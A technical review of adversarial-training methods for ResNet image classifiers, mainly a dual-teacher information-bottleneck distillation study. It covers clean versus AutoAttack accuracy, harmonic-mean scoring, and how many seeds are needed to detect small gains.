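Adversarial training gives measurable robustness but reduces clean accuracy much more. On ImageNet, Fischer and Alemi cite a network whose clean accuracy was 78.81% after ordinary training and 62.32% after adversarial training. Kuang and colleagues combined several bottleneck methods with adversarial training on a ResNet-18. The table gives the clean accuracy of the checkpoints most robust under PGD.

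| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.97% | 57.75% |
| With CEB | 82.87% | 55.17% |
| With HBaR | 84.13% | 59.53% |
| Information bottleneck distillation (IBD) | 83.17% | 58.10% |

An ordinary ResNet-18 scores about 95% on CIFAR-10, so none of these methods recovers much of the lost clean accuracy. CEB lowers it further on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the choice of checkpoint has a larger effect than any of the bottlenecks. Standard adversarial training gained 2.2 points of clean accuracy between its best and last checkpoints, while its robust accuracy fell.

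Part of the loss in clean accuracy may depend on which layers adversarial training changes. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, first trained a ResNet-18 on clean images. They then froze some of its blocks, reinitialised the others and trained those on adversarial examples. Changing only the early blocks reduced both clean and robust accuracy, while changing later ones did less harm. They concluded that adversarial training overwrites useful knowledge, and proposed updating only the weights that matter most for both clean and adversarial images.

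### A second teacher trained on clean images

In IBD, a student network imitates an adversarially trained teacher, which itself makes many mistakes on clean images. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation Through Dual Teachers*, added a teacher trained only on clean images. They tried two versions:

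- **Double distillation** uses the clean teacher's output probabilities as targets for clean images. The robust teacher provides the targets for adversarial images and the internal features for the student to match.
- **Joint distillation** also makes the student match the clean teacher's features on clean images. This matching has a weight of 0.08 in the loss, compared with 0.72 for matching the robust teacher's features.

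The student was a ResNet-18 and both teachers were Wide ResNet-34-10 networks. To combine clean accuracy a and robust accuracy r in one score, Takahashi and colleagues used the harmonic mean,

H = 2ar / (a + r).

The idea comes from Gowda and colleagues, who introduced a score called the Natural-Robustness Ratio. The harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy is zero when a network has no robust accuracy, however high its clean accuracy.

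The main setup used ten PGD steps in training and applied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to all trained parameters. The reproduction of IBD scored 83.25% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 51.81% under AutoAttack, for a harmonic mean of 63.87%. Joint distillation scored 84.02% and 51.89%, for a harmonic mean of 64.16%.

In the alternative setup, they exempted the student's bias terms and the distillation module from weight decay. This change alone caused overfitting, so they also increased the number of PGD steps in training to 20. The table gives both sets of results, with harmonic means calculated from the accuracies.

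| Setup | Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay on everything | IBD | 83.25% | 51.81% | 63.87 |
| | Double distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% | 64.02 |
| | Joint distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% | 64.16 |
| Selective weight decay | IBD | 83.62% | 51.78% | 63.96 |
| | Double distillation | 84.37% | 51.40% | 63.88 |
| | Joint distillation | 84.38% | 51.39% | 63.88 |

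The clean teacher improves the score in one setup and slightly lowers it in the other. (The paper's summary lists 64.09 for double distillation with selective weight decay, which does not follow from the accuracies the paper reports.) Takahashi and colleagues compare each method in its better setup, where joint distillation scores 0.20 higher than IBD.

The attention module, which matches teacher layers to student layers, did little for the original method, IBD. When weight decay was applied to all parameters, the module's weights became uniform after about a dozen epochs. Removing it left clean accuracy at 83.25% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.81% to 51.93%. Joint distillation lost 0.53 points under AutoAttack without the module. Takahashi and colleagues say that clean accuracy also dropped for both dual-teacher methods, but in their figures it rose slightly, from 84.08% to 84.38%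 for double distillation and from 84.02% to 84.04% for joint distillation.

The student's size made much more difference than the second teacher. These results use each method's better setup.

| Student parameters | IBD, clean | IBD, AutoAttack | Joint, clean | Joint, AutoAttack | Change in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78.87% | 44.29% | 79.56% | 43.55% | −0.44 |
| 5 million | 81.91% | 48.82% | 82.07% | 48.11% | −0.52 |
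| 11 million | 83.62% | 51.78% | 84.02% | 51.89% | +0.20 |
| 21 million | 83.93% | 53.52% | 85.08% | 53.36% | +0.23 |

Takahashi and colleagues suggest that a larger student can better handle information from two very different teachers. On CIFAR-100, joint distillation raised clean accuracy from 58.28% to 59.45% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 29.04% to 28.79%. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies rose from 38.76 to 38.79. Training with two teachers took about 1.5 times as long.

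### Are gains this small meaningful?

Takahashi and colleagues report no repeated runs, seeds or error bars. In their main setup, joint distillation scores 51.89% under AutoAttack, which is 0.08 points, or eight of the 10,000 test images, above their reproduction of IBD. The original IBD paper reported 52.11%, which is higher than joint distillation's score and 0.30 points above the reproduction. The gap between the two IBD results is nearly four times joint distillation's advantage.

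The clean gain of 0.77 points is more believable, because joint distillation had higher clean accuracy than IBD in all ten comparisons that the published tables allow. These comparisons cover different setups, student sizes, data sets and loss weights. Under AutoAttack, joint distillation did worse in eight of the ten, and the two exceptions come from the same trained model. The comparisons are not independent, but they suggest that the clean teacher mostly trades a little robustness for a little clean accuracy.

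Tuning α, which sets how much of the loss comes from adversarial images, can give plain IBD a similar score. Lowering α from 0.9, the value used in the main experiments, to 0.85 gave 83.65% accuracy on clean images and 52.07% under AutoAttack. The harmonic mean of the two is 64.19, slightly above the best result for joint distillation.

The study also lacks a control that uses the true labels for clean images and the robust teacher for adversarial ones. If this control raised clean accuracy just as much, the clean teacher would be unnecessary.

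### Comparing defences fairly

A harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy cannot replace a comparison at equal clean accuracy, because it weights the two arbitrarily. At 84% clean and 52% robust accuracy, a point of robust accuracy raises the mean about 2.6 times as much as a point of clean accuracy, but a user may value them quite differently. B-MTARD, an earlier method with two teachers, scored 89.52% on clean images and 45.12% under AutoAttack, so its harmonic mean is only 60.00. Yet it would classify more images correctly than joint distillation if fewer than about 45% of them were adversarial. An ordinary network with 95.3% clean accuracy and no robustness would also outperform joint distillation if fewer than about 18% of the images were adversarial. Such averages are of little use for a system in which one successful attack is a disaster.

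A better method is to vary a setting that trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, such as α, β or the perturbation limit used in training, then plot the two accuracies for each defence and compare the curves at the same clean accuracy. In the α experiments, interpolating between joint distillation's results gives about 51.7% under AutoAttack at 83.65% clean accuracy, where IBD has 52.07%. IBD has no result near 84% because Takahashi and colleagues did not lower α below 0.85. Running IBD with α at 0.8 and 0.7 would show whether the clean teacher achieves anything that changing α cannot.

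Researchers should also test all the models against the same strong attack, as in the test protocol for bottleneck models. They should choose each model's checkpoint by the same rule, using a separate validation set.

The number of seeds needed to detect a difference in accuracy depends on its size. In the HBaR experiments, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 points. At 0.2 points, five runs per method can detect a difference of about 0.25 points, using a two-standard-error criterion. Detecting 0.08 points would take about 50 runs per method. The number of collapsed runs also belongs in the results, stated separately so that these runs do not distort the average for the models that trained.
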